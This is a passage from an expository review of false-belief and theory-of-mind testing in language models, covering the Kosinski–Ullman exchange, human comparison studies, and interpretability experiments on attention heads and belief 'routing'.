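Across the whole sample, larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Adults also find true-belief stories slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller than in the models. Training models as assistants somewhat reduced the influence of the last sentence, while training them to reason increased it. The reasoning result may not be a good guide to how such models normally perform, because the researchers measured next-word probabilities without letting the models write out their reasoning first.

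Rivière and colleagues followed the 13-billion-parameter model through its training and found that the verb began to matter quite late. Towards the end of the main stage, accuracy suddenly dropped on true-belief stories ending in "thinks". These should be the easiest stories, since David knows everything the reader knows and a model could get them right just by reporting where the wine is. At about the same time, accuracy rose on false-belief stories that ended with an action. The later assistant training improved accuracy on those stories further but did not remove the problem with "thinks".

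Like Ullman, they then asked about the second character, changing the name in the last sentence from David to Marta. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave "garage" the higher probability. It also favored "garage" more strongly when David had missed the move.

To check whether the model had kept track of what happened, Rivière and colleagues also asked about the events. The model learned to give the object's first and last locations before it learned to answer the questions about beliefs, and it usually did better on the location questions. It could also identify who had moved the object. But when asked who had put the object in its first place, it tended to name the mover again throughout training. Rewording the questions made no difference. The model could therefore answer that Marta had moved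 the wine but not that she knew where it was. It did better on what David believed, although it couldn't identify him as the person who had put the wine in the garage, which is why he believed it was there.

Someone who answers the question about David correctly by following the story would not normally make these mistakes. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities, to the verb and to signs that someone missed something, rather than a single understanding of who believes what. The model is modest by current standards, and a stronger one may well connect these facts. Its errors show how a model can score highly on one kind of sentence without making that connection.

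Kouwenhoven and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the 7-billion-parameter model after its training as an assistant. They gave it pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, and subtracted its internal numbers for one ending from those for the other to get what they call a "think vector". When they added this vector while the model processed a story that ended with an action, its answers became more like those it gave after "thinks", better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Subtracting the vector while the model processed true-belief stories with "thinks" improved the answers. They built the vector from eleven of the twelve stories and tested it on the twelfth, so it couldn't have carried over details of the test story. The experiment shows that the difference between the endings influences the answer, but it compared only two verbs, so it doesn't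 show whether "believes" or "assumes" would have the same effect.

### From a puppet show to a text

A preschooler taking the Sally-Anne test watches dolls and listens to a story. She can see that Sally is out of the room when Anne takes the marble. To give the test to a language model, someone has to put the scene into words and decide what to mention.

Hu and colleagues point out that presenting a false-belief test in writing changes it. People watching a scene pick out what matters from a great deal that doesn't, but readers assume that the writer had a reason for including each sentence. In the paper's example, Sam finds a transparent plastic bag of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate". Suppose the text adds that she can't smell or taste what is in the bag. If people were acting this out, that would tell us almost nothing, because nobody expects to taste popcorn through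 plastic. In a text, the writer seems to be ruling out every way of finding out except the label, so a reader may wrongly conclude that Sam believes the label, even though she can see the popcorn. Hu and colleagues admit that the example is a little contrived.

Another of their examples comes from a published set of test stories. A hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label says "video files". An engineer finds it, and her boss tells her to ignore the label, so the right answer is that she thinks it holds audio. But "yet" and "confusingly" lead the reader to expect that somebody will be confused, and a model that follows this hint will answer "video". In a standard story without the boss, the same hint would lead to the right answer.

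A written test can also state something that the test-taker would otherwise have to notice. One of the stories that Trott and colleagues used states that Ed doesn't see Seana move his keys. A child watching a similar scene acted out with dolls has to notice this herself, which is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

True-belief stories have a different problem, because few people would bother to write that David watched his wine go into the fridge and later fetched it from there. When a written story mentions that an object has moved and its owner has come back, the owner is usually about to be surprised. A model trained on such stories could learn to expect a mistake from the plot alone, which may be partly why larger models do worse when there is no mistake. Rakoczy's group explains older children's trouble with true-belief questions in a similar way. Researchers could test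 the idea for OLMo 2 by searching its training data for stories in which the owner watches the move.

Hu and colleagues think people may be better than models at ignoring such hints when they know they are taking a test. They also suspect that training as an assistant makes models worse at ignoring them, because it rewards models for finding a helpful meaning in whatever the user mentions. Assistant training slightly weakened the effect of "thinks", which doesn't support that suspicion, but this result concerns only one kind of hint.

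Showing a model pictures or video would remove some of these distortions, but only if the model can reliably follow a filmed scene. With written stories, researchers can at least give people the same text. The 613 adults read the same passages as the models, so their scores are a fairer comparison than those of preschoolers who watched Sally leave the room.

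## Control stories and altered stories

A preschooler who doesn't understand false beliefs says that Sally will look in the box, because the marble is there. The standard question reveals this mistake, so psychologists could rely mainly on control questions, which check that the child remembers the story. A language model that has learned the template makes the opposite mistake, answering "the basket" even when Sally knows the marble was moved. The standard question can't reveal this, because "the basket" is the right answer in the standard story. Detecting it requires a *true-belief control*, a second story in which Sally watches the move and the right answer is "the box".

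A true-belief story alone is no better, since a model can answer correctly by reporting where the marble is. Researchers have to use both kinds of story and give credit only to a model that gets both right. The first widely discussed result for language models came from false-belief stories alone.

### Eight changes to two stories

Kosinski (2023) gave false-belief tasks to several generations of GPT-3. Models from before 2022 solved almost none of them. The version from January 2022 solved 70%, and davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 93%. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label, but she has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. When the next sentence began "She believes that the bag is full of", davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the story said that Sam was delighted with her find and continued "She loves eating",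 the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 82%.

Kosinski also swapped the contents and the label, so a model that merely favored the word "chocolate" would have failed one of the two versions. But a model that always repeated the label would have passed both.

Ullman soon replied with eight altered stories. Four were versions of the popcorn story. The other four came from a task in which John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. On the original version of this task, davinci-003 assigned "basket" a probability of 98%. Ullman either removed the reason for the false belief or asked about a character who never held a false belief. The table shows the probability that davinci-003 assigned to the wrong answer after two different final sentences.

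| Change to the story | "believes" or "thinks" | "loves eating" or "will look for" |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box | 97% | 74% |
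| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more probable in 15 of the 16 cases. Ullman argues that the question about Mark should be no harder than the one about John. But davinci-003 gave the same answer for both men, as a model would if it had learned from Sally-Anne stories that people look where the object isn't.

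Some of the altered stories have clearer right answers than others. If Sam can't read, she has no way of telling what is in the bag, so neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is right. Ullman expects only that she won't believe it is chocolate, but the model has to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", which is hard to do in a way that means she has no idea. The story about Mark adds that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might make a reader wonder whether the cat has moved again. The story in which Sam fills the bag herself leaves much less room for doubt.

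In every row, the model favoured the wrong answer more after "believes" or "thinks" than after the other sentence. For Mark, the difference was 45 percentage points. Trott and colleagues later found that "thinks" makes open models more likely to choose the original location, whatever the character saw, so the verb may account for some of these errors.

### Sixteen answers for one task

Kosinski revised the tasks twice in 2023 after comments from reviewers. The original cat story stated that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". The revised story leaves this out and says only that he comes home and wants to play with the cat, so a model has to infer that he doesn't know what happened.

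The larger change was to add true-belief controls. Each of Kosinski's 40 tasks has four basic stories. In the cat task's false-belief story, Mark moves the cat while John is away. In the three controls, Mark moves it while John watches, moves it and then tells John on the phone, or takes it out, plays with it and puts it back. Another four stories repeat these with the basket and the box swapped. After each of the eight stories, the model completes one sentence about where the cat is and another about where John will look. It solves the task only if all 16 answers are right.

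The next table shows how some simple rules would do on the sentences about John. The last column assumes that a model using the rule also gets the eight sentences about the cat right.

| Rule | Moved while John is away | John watches | John hears by phone | Mark puts it back | Answers right, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the real place | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 14 |
| Name the first place | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 12 |
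| Assume that John is mistaken | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Follow what John knows | Right | Right | Right | Right | 16 |

Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered every question correctly, so a model that ignored John's beliefs would solve no tasks. If he had averaged the answers instead, that model could have scored 88%.

This scoring also makes a model unlikely to solve a task by luck. A model that guesses between two answers every time has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of getting all 16 right. A more realistic worry is a model that follows the story but guesses about John. It has to guess only eight answers, so its chance is 1 in 256. Across 40 tasks, it would have about a 14% chance of solving at least one and about a 1% chance of solving two or more. If only the false-belief story and its reversed version counted, its chance on each task would be 1 in 4,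 and it would solve about ten of the 40.

GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks (75%). It did better on unexpected contents (90%) than on unexpected transfer (60%). The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 5%, and davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 each solved 20%. Luck can't explain GPT-4's score. Kosinski also thinks a superficial pattern in the wording is unlikely to give the right answer to a false-belief story, to three slightly different true-belief stories, and to the reversed versions of all four.

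Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After each addition, GPT-4 completed a sentence in which Sam tells a friend that she has found a bag full of something. Before the story began, it usually wrote "money". After the first sentence, which says that the bag is full of popcorn, it wrote "popcorn" 98.8% of the time. It moved towards "chocolate" when the story mentioned the label, and settled on it once the story said that Sam didn't look inside. So GPT-4 was responding to the sentences that matter. But a model that had learned the template might do the same, because those sentences make this a typical unexpected-contents story, so the true-belief controls are better evidence.

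### What the drop from 60% to 20% shows

Before the revisions, davinci-003 had solved 90% of the tasks. It solved 60% of the revised ones, and 20% when it also had to pass the true-belief controls. The drop seems to support Ullman's view that the model was following a pattern, though part of it would have happened anyway, because the controls raised the number of answers a model had to get right from four to 16. A model that makes occasional, unrelated mistakes and gets all four answers right 60% of the time would get all 16 right only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time, slightly less than the 20% observed.

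So the drop is equally consistent with a model that names the first place and one that is merely unreliable. To tell which, we would need to know whether the mistakes were concentrated in the true-belief stories. Kosinski's tasks and code are public, so somebody could check this for any model that is still available.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with the scores of six-year-olds in Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis, but those children did not have to get 16 answers right to pass. A child who answered each question correctly 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would get all 16 right only 44% of the time. Fabricius's and Rakoczy's groups also found that children of this age have particular trouble with true-belief stories. A six-year-old might therefore do much worse than GPT-4 on Kosinski's version of the test.

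Kosinski also objected to Ullman's method. Ullman had taken two of the 40 tasks and written eight stories that davinci-003 got wrong. Kosinski argued that this doesn't show how often the model would fail on other stories, just as seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show how common each kind is. The objection is fair if the question is how often the model succeeds, but Ullman was asking how it succeeds. A few failures can be enough to answer that if anybody who understands false beliefs would have got those stories right. Ullman assumed that people would, but had not tested this on anyone.

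### People fail some of the altered stories too

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They wrote three stories about moved objects. In one, Lucy leaves a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and Mia moves it to the fridge. Each story had a standard version and four others based on Ullman's changes to the cat story. They gave each of 757 people a single story, so nobody could learn from an earlier one, and gave every story to each model 15 times in separate chats.

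People did badly when the containers were transparent, and when the juice was *on* the cupboard and then *on* the fridge. Like the models, they often said that Lucy would look where she had left the juice. They did better when Mia had told Lucy she was going to move it, and when the question was about Mia. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the containers were transparent, when "in" was changed to "on", and when Mia had told Lucy her plan. LLaMA2-70B did about as badly, but consistently answered the question about Mia correctly.

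Strachan and colleagues point out that in the two versions people found hard, Lucy can learn where the juice is only after she comes back, whereas in the other two the relevant character knows beforehand. The question "Where will she look for the orange juice?" may add to the difficulty, because it suggests that Lucy has not spotted the juice yet, in which case she would sensibly start with the cupboard. This explanation works less well when the juice is on top of the fridge, because in that story she looks around the room.

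How much a model's failure shows depends on how people do on the same story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people who understand false beliefs answer the transparent version as Ullman expected, compared with 10% of those who don't. A failure then lowers the probability that a model understands false beliefs from 0.5 to only 0.4. If the figures for answering correctly about the person who moved the object are 90% and 10%, a failure on that question lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The davinci-003 model's mistake about Mark is therefore better evidence for Ullman's conclusion than its mistake about the glass chest.

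People coped with the story about Mia's message, but GPT-4 did not. Its failure is surprising because one of Kosinski's controls also used a phone call, and GPT-4 must have passed that control in the 12 of 20 unexpected-transfer tasks it solved. The order of events may be the reason. In Kosinski's cat story, Mark calls at the very end and says that the cat is now in the box. In the story about Lucy, Mia says what she is going to do, and Lucy comes home later. Ullman had already noticed that davinci-003 was much more likely to follow the label if Sam read it at the end of the story. Perhaps GPT-4 also gave too much weight to whatever came last, or the two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-4.

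### Supplying the missing step

Auxiliary demands, such as the planning in Lena's passport problem, can hide a model's ability. Altered stories usually add such demands. In the story with the transparent popcorn bag, a model must interpret "transparent" correctly, predict that Sam will look at the bag, and infer that she will recognise the popcorn. A model that handles false beliefs well could still fail at any of these steps.

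Natalie Shapira and colleagues made the same change to more of Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right, where guessing would have given 50%. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which step the models were missing. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream in the freezer, labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The model has to complete "She loves eating" with either "ice cream" or "jam". Pi and colleagues added one or more of the missing steps to the text and measured how much this helped. They used 14 stories and ran each version of each story 20 times.

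| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

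Kosinski suggested that davinci-003 might have failed on transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. These results count against that explanation, at least for the two later models, because explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Stating explicitly that Anna looks and that she recognises what she sees did help.

A simple model shows how much each step contributes. Suppose that GPT-4 chooses ice cream only if it makes every step, and otherwise falls back on the label. Its score is then the product of the success rates at each step:

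score = P(Anna looks) × P(she recognises the contents) × P(remaining steps)

With the first two steps supplied, GPT-4 scored 90%, so it succeeded at the remaining steps about 90% of the time. With only the first supplied, it scored 40%, so it made the second step 40/90, or about 45%, of the time. With neither supplied, it scored 20%, so it made the first step 20/40, or half, of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives the original 20%. A model can therefore score below chance without generally failing to follow beliefs, because missing a step leads it to the wrong answer rather than to a guess.

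The effect of each step is less certain, because the added words could help for other reasons. Pi and colleagues included the last two versions to check this. Mentioning the label again lowered the score from 40% to 27%, so the models seem to be sensitive to which object was mentioned most recently. The sentence about visualising raised it to 56%. Any mention of Anna's mind may help, or GPT-4 may have taken "visualises what is inside" to imply that she had seen it.

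When the text said that Anna recognised the ice cream, GPT-4 usually answered accordingly, even though the story still had a misleading label and looked much like the standard one. So GPT-4 did not simply repeat the label in every story of this type. Pi and colleagues conclude that it was doing something more sophisticated than superficial pattern matching, but less robust than human theory of mind.

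The missing step is only partly auxiliary, however. Knowing the word "transparent" has little to do with other minds, but knowing that people recognise what they look at is part of understanding how they form beliefs. Pi and colleagues make this point themselves. O'Neill's experiment with the toy on the shelf showed that two-year-olds already take some account of what a parent has seen. GPT-4 seems to have been better at using information about what a character knew than at working out what the character knew, and a false-belief test is supposed to measure both.

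It would help to know how people do on Anna's story. Pi and colleagues write that people in Strachan's study also struggled with the transparent version of the unexpected-contents task, but those people read only stories about moved objects. In Lucy's story, the question "Where will she look?" may lead readers to think she hasn't noticed the juice. Nothing similar in Anna's story suggests that she has overlooked the ice cream, so people may find it easier.

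### The letter of 2025

Pang and colleagues responded to the published version of Kosinski's study with a letter in the same journal. They drew on a rule from animal research, Morgan's Canon, under which behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental ability if a lower one would do. They granted that the rule may lack justification, but thought that ignoring simple associative learning was also a mistake.

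Their test for explicit training, mentioned earlier, is whether a model finds a false belief where there is none, such as in a story with a transparent container. They took the idea from an experiment on whether chimpanzees can use their own experience to work out what a competitor sees.

But Strachan and colleagues had already found this error in GPT-4 and in many adults, who presumably had not practised false-belief tests much. The error is therefore weak evidence that a model was explicitly trained on such tests. A model that avoids the error may still have been trained on them, since a developer could include transparent containers among the examples.

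Pang and colleagues suspect explicit training partly because scores jumped so suddenly between models. Kosinski's strict scoring, which requires all 16 answers in a task to be right, may have exaggerated the jump. If mistakes are unrelated, a model that solves 20% of the tasks gets about 90% of individual answers right, because 0.90¹⁶ is a little under 0.2. A model that solves 75% gets about 98% right. That improvement is substantial, but better general language skills could explain it without any special training on false beliefs.

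Their letter also suggests training older models on similar text to see whether those models' scores rise. The experiments with small Qwen models described earlier were similar, and practice alone raised scores, mostly on the kinds of question the models had practised. Training can therefore produce such gains, but the experiments don't show that it produced GPT-4's. Kosinski does not appear to have answered the letter in print.

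### Passing the alterations after 2023

All of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. Ullman expected that a later model might pass the eight stories, and many current ones may well do so. But the stories and their expected answers have been online since 2023, and other writers keep retelling them, so newer models may have seen them in training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, describes the popcorn story and says that Ullman's changes remove the false belief. Ullman anticipated this problem and apologised in a footnote for "likely shooting future researchers in the foot".

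A model may have trained on the altered stories, just as earlier models had trained on Sally and Anne, and its developers may have trained it to correct the published failures. A pass still rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to always name the first place. But it doesn't show whether the model works out what John can see or has just learned to change its answer when a story contains the word "transparent".

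A failure is more informative now than it was in 2023, because the model has had a better chance to learn the answer. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, released well after Ullman's article, still gave the wrong answer about Marta, who had moved the wine herself. People handle that kind of question fairly well, so the story is unlikely to be the cause of the failure.

To find out what a successful model has learned, researchers could pair each published alteration with a new story that keeps the telltale detail but changes the answer back:

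| Published alteration | Right answer | New counterpart | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat's containers are transparent | The box | They are transparent, but John comes home in a power cut and can't see anything | The chest, where he left the cat |
| Mark phones John about the move | The box | Mark leaves a voicemail that John never plays | The basket |
| A friend tells Sam to ignore the label | Popcorn | The friend was talking about a different bag | Chocolate |

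A model that changes its answer whenever a story contains "transparent", "phones" or "friend" will get the counterparts wrong, while one that tracks what the character has learned should get both columns right. Researchers would need to test the counterparts on people first, since the example of Lucy's juice shows how easily a researcher can misjudge what readers will find obvious. Separate scores for each kind of story would also be more useful than a single all-or-nothing score, because they would show whether a model makes more mistakes on one kind than another.

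Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that the usual tests don't check for a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, which is what a theory of mind is meant to be. Stories with different right answers can rule out shortcuts, but a language model might still get a perfect score by some method that nobody has thought to test for.

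## Whether models solve the task as people do

A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has answered only one question. Psychologists take the answer as a sign that the child can also make sense of lies and misunderstandings, because they assume that the child used roughly the same process as other people, who can understand such things. Driving tests rely on a similar assumption. Examiners don't check every condition a driver may face, such as night, snow or an unfamiliar town, because people see, steer and learn in much the same way, and those who can drive on one set of streets can usually drive on others.

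If a model reaches the answer by a different process than people do, passing one short test doesn't show that it has the wider ability to reason about other people's minds. Its process might work only for stories about moved objects, or for far more. Researchers have begun to find out by looking inside models and giving them more tests.

### Photographs and signposts

The main evidence about what kind of process people use comes from the false-photograph task, which three-year-olds fail just as they fail false-belief tests. Deborah Zaitchik published the task in 1990 to find out whether young children's difficulty is specific to minds, according to the abstract on PsychTable. Their failure with photographs suggests a more general problem with records that no longer match the world.

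Autistic children can pass the photograph task and still fail the false-belief task. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports the same pattern in deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign. So the false-belief task seems to require something that the photograph task doesn't.

It is less clear whether this extra requirement concerns minds. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, describes the objection to the comparison that a "false" photograph of a van by the lake is still a true record of where the van was, whereas Sally's belief is wrong about where her marble is now. A signpost is a better match because it, too, can be wrong about the present. In the false-sign task, an arrow points to an ice-cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the experimenter asks where the signpost shows the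 van to be.

Children's scores on the signpost and belief tasks are strongly correlated, even after researchers control for age and scores on the photograph task. Training on either the signpost or the belief task can improve performance on the other, but training does not carry over between the photograph and belief tasks.

Autistic children also have trouble with signposts that point the wrong way. In one experiment that needed very little language, a signpost behind a screen turned towards the one of two boxes that held a hidden object. The child heard it move but could not see where it pointed. The experimenter then swapped the boxes and briefly showed the arrow, which now pointed to the wrong box, so the child had to choose the other one. Autistic children with a verbal age of four to ten mostly failed this task and a matching one about a woman with a false belief, as younger children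 without autism did. The autistic children coped with separate tests of memory and self-control. Leekam, who worked on this research, concludes that their difficulty is with false representations of the present, whether or not a mind is involved.

Other psychologists still think people have a specialised system for beliefs. False-belief testing assumes that a child who passes has the same ability as other people, and that assumption doesn't depend on who is right. It would still hold if all children used a general understanding of misleading representations.

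### What brain scans add

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence that people use similar mechanisms. Volunteers in a scanner read short stories and answer a question about each. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives typical examples. In the belief story, Julia sees an ice-cream van set off for the lake but doesn't see it turn towards the town hall. In the photograph story, she takes a picture of the van by a pond, and the van then drives to the market place. Researchers subtract brain activity during the photograph stories from activity during the belief stories. Both kinds of story require the reader to distinguish an old location from a new one, so the remaining activity should reflect thinking about minds.

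*Taking common ground into account* reports the usual result, that several regions were more active for beliefs, including the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The comparison is so well established that *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* uses it to locate theory-of-mind regions in individual volunteers. Sahin and colleagues, whose study of language models is described below, cite evidence that activity in the right junction also reflects *what* somebody is thought to believe, whether or not the belief is true.

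These regions may not be reserved for beliefs. The subtraction compares a false belief with an outdated photograph, so it has the weakness that Leekam describes. One of the regions, in the middle of the frontal lobe, was equally active for stories about people's thoughts and stories about their appearance or bodily sensations, according to *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*. The temporo-parietal junction also responds to tasks involving memory, attention and language, as *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* points out. I think the scans are better evidence that adults resemble one another than that any region is specialised for beliefs, and the resemblance is what matters for a false-belief test.

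Researchers have tried the same kind of subtraction on language models. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) compares the activity of a model's units on theory-of-mind items and control items, and uses the difference to select at most 1% of them. It then sets those units to zero to see what the model can no longer do. For comparison, it does the same to an equal number of unresponsive units. The paper reports evidence that theory of mind in language models is linked to *pragmatic reasoning*, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

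### Swapping one attention head at a time

Sahin and colleagues looked for the process a model uses to solve the task. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers with 40 *attention heads* in each. At each token, an attention head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, combines information from them in proportion to the weights, and outputs the result as a list of numbers. At the end of the question "Where would Alice go to find the truck?", for example, a head might assign a large weight to "Elm Avenue" earlier in the story.

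The researchers wrote matched prompts in three domains. In each domain, something records how things were, and that record is either outdated or still current when the question is asked.

| Domain | Record is out of date | Record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice drives away before Bob moves his food truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| Photograph | The photographer takes the picture before the move | The photographer takes the picture after the move |
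| Python program | List *b* is a separate copy of list *a*, and then *a* changes | *b* is only another name for *a*, and then *a* changes |

In the Python programs, the question is what *b* contains at a particular position after *a* changes. That position keeps its old value if *b* is a separate copy of the list, and has the new value if *b* is another name for the same list.

The researchers move a head's output from one prompt to another to find out what the head contributes. Suppose that in one story the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane and Alice misses the move, so she will go to Elm Avenue. In a second story the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue and Alice watches, so she will also go to Elm Avenue. The researchers run the model on the first story and save one head's output at the last token. They then run it on the second story, replacing that head's output with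 the saved one.

If the head carries the name of the answer, nothing should change, because the answer is Elm Avenue in both stories. But if it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should treat her belief as out of date in the second story too, and its answer should shift towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was at first, even though that answer is wrong for both stories.

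The researchers measured the shift with the model's *logits*, the numbers it computes for possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities:

score = (logit of Juniper Lane − logit of Elm Avenue, with the swap) − (the same difference without the swap)

A score of 1 means the swap multiplied the odds of Juniper Lane over Elm Avenue by about 2.7. The strongest single head averaged about 5.4 on the belief stories, equivalent to multiplying the odds by more than 200.

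A second comparison used two stories in which Alice misses the move, with the streets swapped so that the right answers differ. An attention head should change the model's answer if it carries the answer itself, but not if it carries only the information that Alice's belief is out of date.

### Detecting a mismatch, then retrieving the answer

The two comparisons identified mostly different heads. Of the model's 1,920 heads, 49 had a reliable effect when the stories differed in whether Alice's belief was out of date, and most of the strong ones were in layers 29 to 35. When the stories differed in the answer, 34 heads had a reliable effect, mainly in layers 36 to 46. Sahin and colleagues conclude that a middle group of heads registers whether a representation no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer.

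If these are separate steps, their effects should add up when two stories differ in both respects, and they nearly did. The sum of each head's two scores correlated at 0.98 with its score in this third comparison. Google's Gemma-2-27B-it gave a similar result.

The researchers then compared the heads across domains by correlating the scores of all 1,920 heads on one kind of prompt with their scores on another.

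| What differs between the prompts | Belief and photograph | Belief and Python | Photograph and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the record is out of date | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| The answer | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Most heads have little effect in any domain, so these figures depend mostly on a few dozen strong ones. Still, those heads are largely the same whether the model answers a question about Alice or about a Python list.

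The same heads could carry a different signal in each domain. To check this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of the heads that mattered for outdated beliefs and calculated, separately for each domain, how each head's average output differed between outdated and up-to-date prompts. They then added the difference from one domain to the heads' outputs in another, scaled to the usual size for that domain, and measured how far the model moved towards the wrong answer. The table gives this effect as a percentage of the effect of the domain's own signal.

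| Signal taken from | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Python | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal taken from stories about photographs changed the answers about Alice slightly more than the signal from stories about beliefs did. Even the Python signal had three quarters of the effect. When the researchers put the same signals into the wrong heads among the 22, the answers barely changed. But transfer in the other direction was weaker, particularly from Python to photographs, so the three domains share only part of the signal.

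The evidence is weaker on how the middle heads influence the later ones. Sahin and colleagues think that they direct the later heads' attention to the old place or the new one. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads normally gave about 11.5% of their attention to the old place and 3.5% to the current one. After the researchers subtracted the mismatch signal, the current place received more. But the model's accuracy on these stories fell only from 97% to 94%, and a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 93% to 64%, while a random change lowered it to 86%.

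### What follows for recall and for belief

Recall of Sally-Anne stories can't easily explain these results, because memorizing the usual ending wouldn't be expected to make a model use the same attention heads for a Python list. The results are also evidence against a template that applies only to stories, with characters who leave a room and come back.

The belief and photograph stories don't rule out the shortcut "name the first place" as cleanly. In all of them, the right answer for an outdated record is the place mentioned first, so a head that signals "use the first place" would look just like one that signals "out of date". Sahin and colleagues also wrote pairs of Python programs in which the answer stood at exactly the same position in the text. Swapping the heads' outputs still changed the model's preference, by roughly 90 to 99% as much as in unmatched pairs, so the effect doesn't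 depend on the answer's exact position.

The model may still be using a more abstract rule, such as "if the record was separated from its source before the change, give the old value". Sahin and colleagues accept that their regular prompts allow for such templates. But a rule that handles beliefs, photographs and programs is much more general than a remembered story, and it is correct for simple cases. The experiment doesn't show how the model would have learned such a rule. Training on false-belief stories may have strengthened these heads, or general training on text and code may have been enough.

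Sahin and colleagues found no sign of a belief-specific ability on these tasks, though they point out that other parts of the model might still be specific to beliefs. Their comparison also has the problem that Leekam describes in research on children. The photographs and copied lists are outdated, but they don't misrepresent the present. A version with signposts would be easy to write. If the signal for signposts transferred to beliefs better than the signal for photographs, the model would be treating misleading records differently from outdated ones, as children seem to.

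Each story also concerns one person's belief about one change, with two possible answers. If Alice misses the truck's move and Bob doesn't, a signal that something is out of date isn't enough to answer questions about both of them, because the model must also connect that signal with Alice and not with Bob. OLMo 2 got this connection wrong for Marta, who had moved the wine herself. Sahin and colleagues name this problem as a target for later work, along with beliefs about beliefs, characters who receive several pieces of news, and the varied plots of ExploreToM.

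### One slot for what is true and what Anna thinks

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier with a different method. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, they tested versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They gave the models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the facts.

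At each token, the model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers searched for a small set of weighted combinations of these numbers that would change the model's answer when they copied it from one run to another. They found two such sets, at different points in the text.

One part of the model, at the token for the colour, holds the value. The researchers call it a *slot*. They selected it because it controlled answers about Anna's belief, but it had about 90% as much effect on answers about reality. So this part of the model does not store beliefs and facts separately.

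The other part, at the end of the question, selects which value to report. The researchers call it a *router*. They tested it by copying it from a text in which somebody has a belief about a different object of a different colour, say a green bowl. If the router carried a colour, the model should have answered "green". In every test, the model instead changed its answer from the usual "red" to "blue", the colour that Anna believes the cup to be.

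A search for parts that change a model's answer can find ones the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also removed the router from ordinary runs. This lowered OLMo 2's score on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

Most of these texts state what Anna believes, so the model only has to report it, whereas a false-belief test requires the model to infer it. Steele and colleagues therefore included stories in which a character sees one person paint a cup but doesn't see another person do so. The part of the model that controlled its answers about stated beliefs also controlled most of its answers about these inferred ones. Changing which painter the character saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases.

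Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), extends the work to paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. The researchers found a router for one kind of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and tried it on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part of the model and 1 is the router's effect in its original context, its effect in the other contexts averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models. Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical situations than other contexts were.

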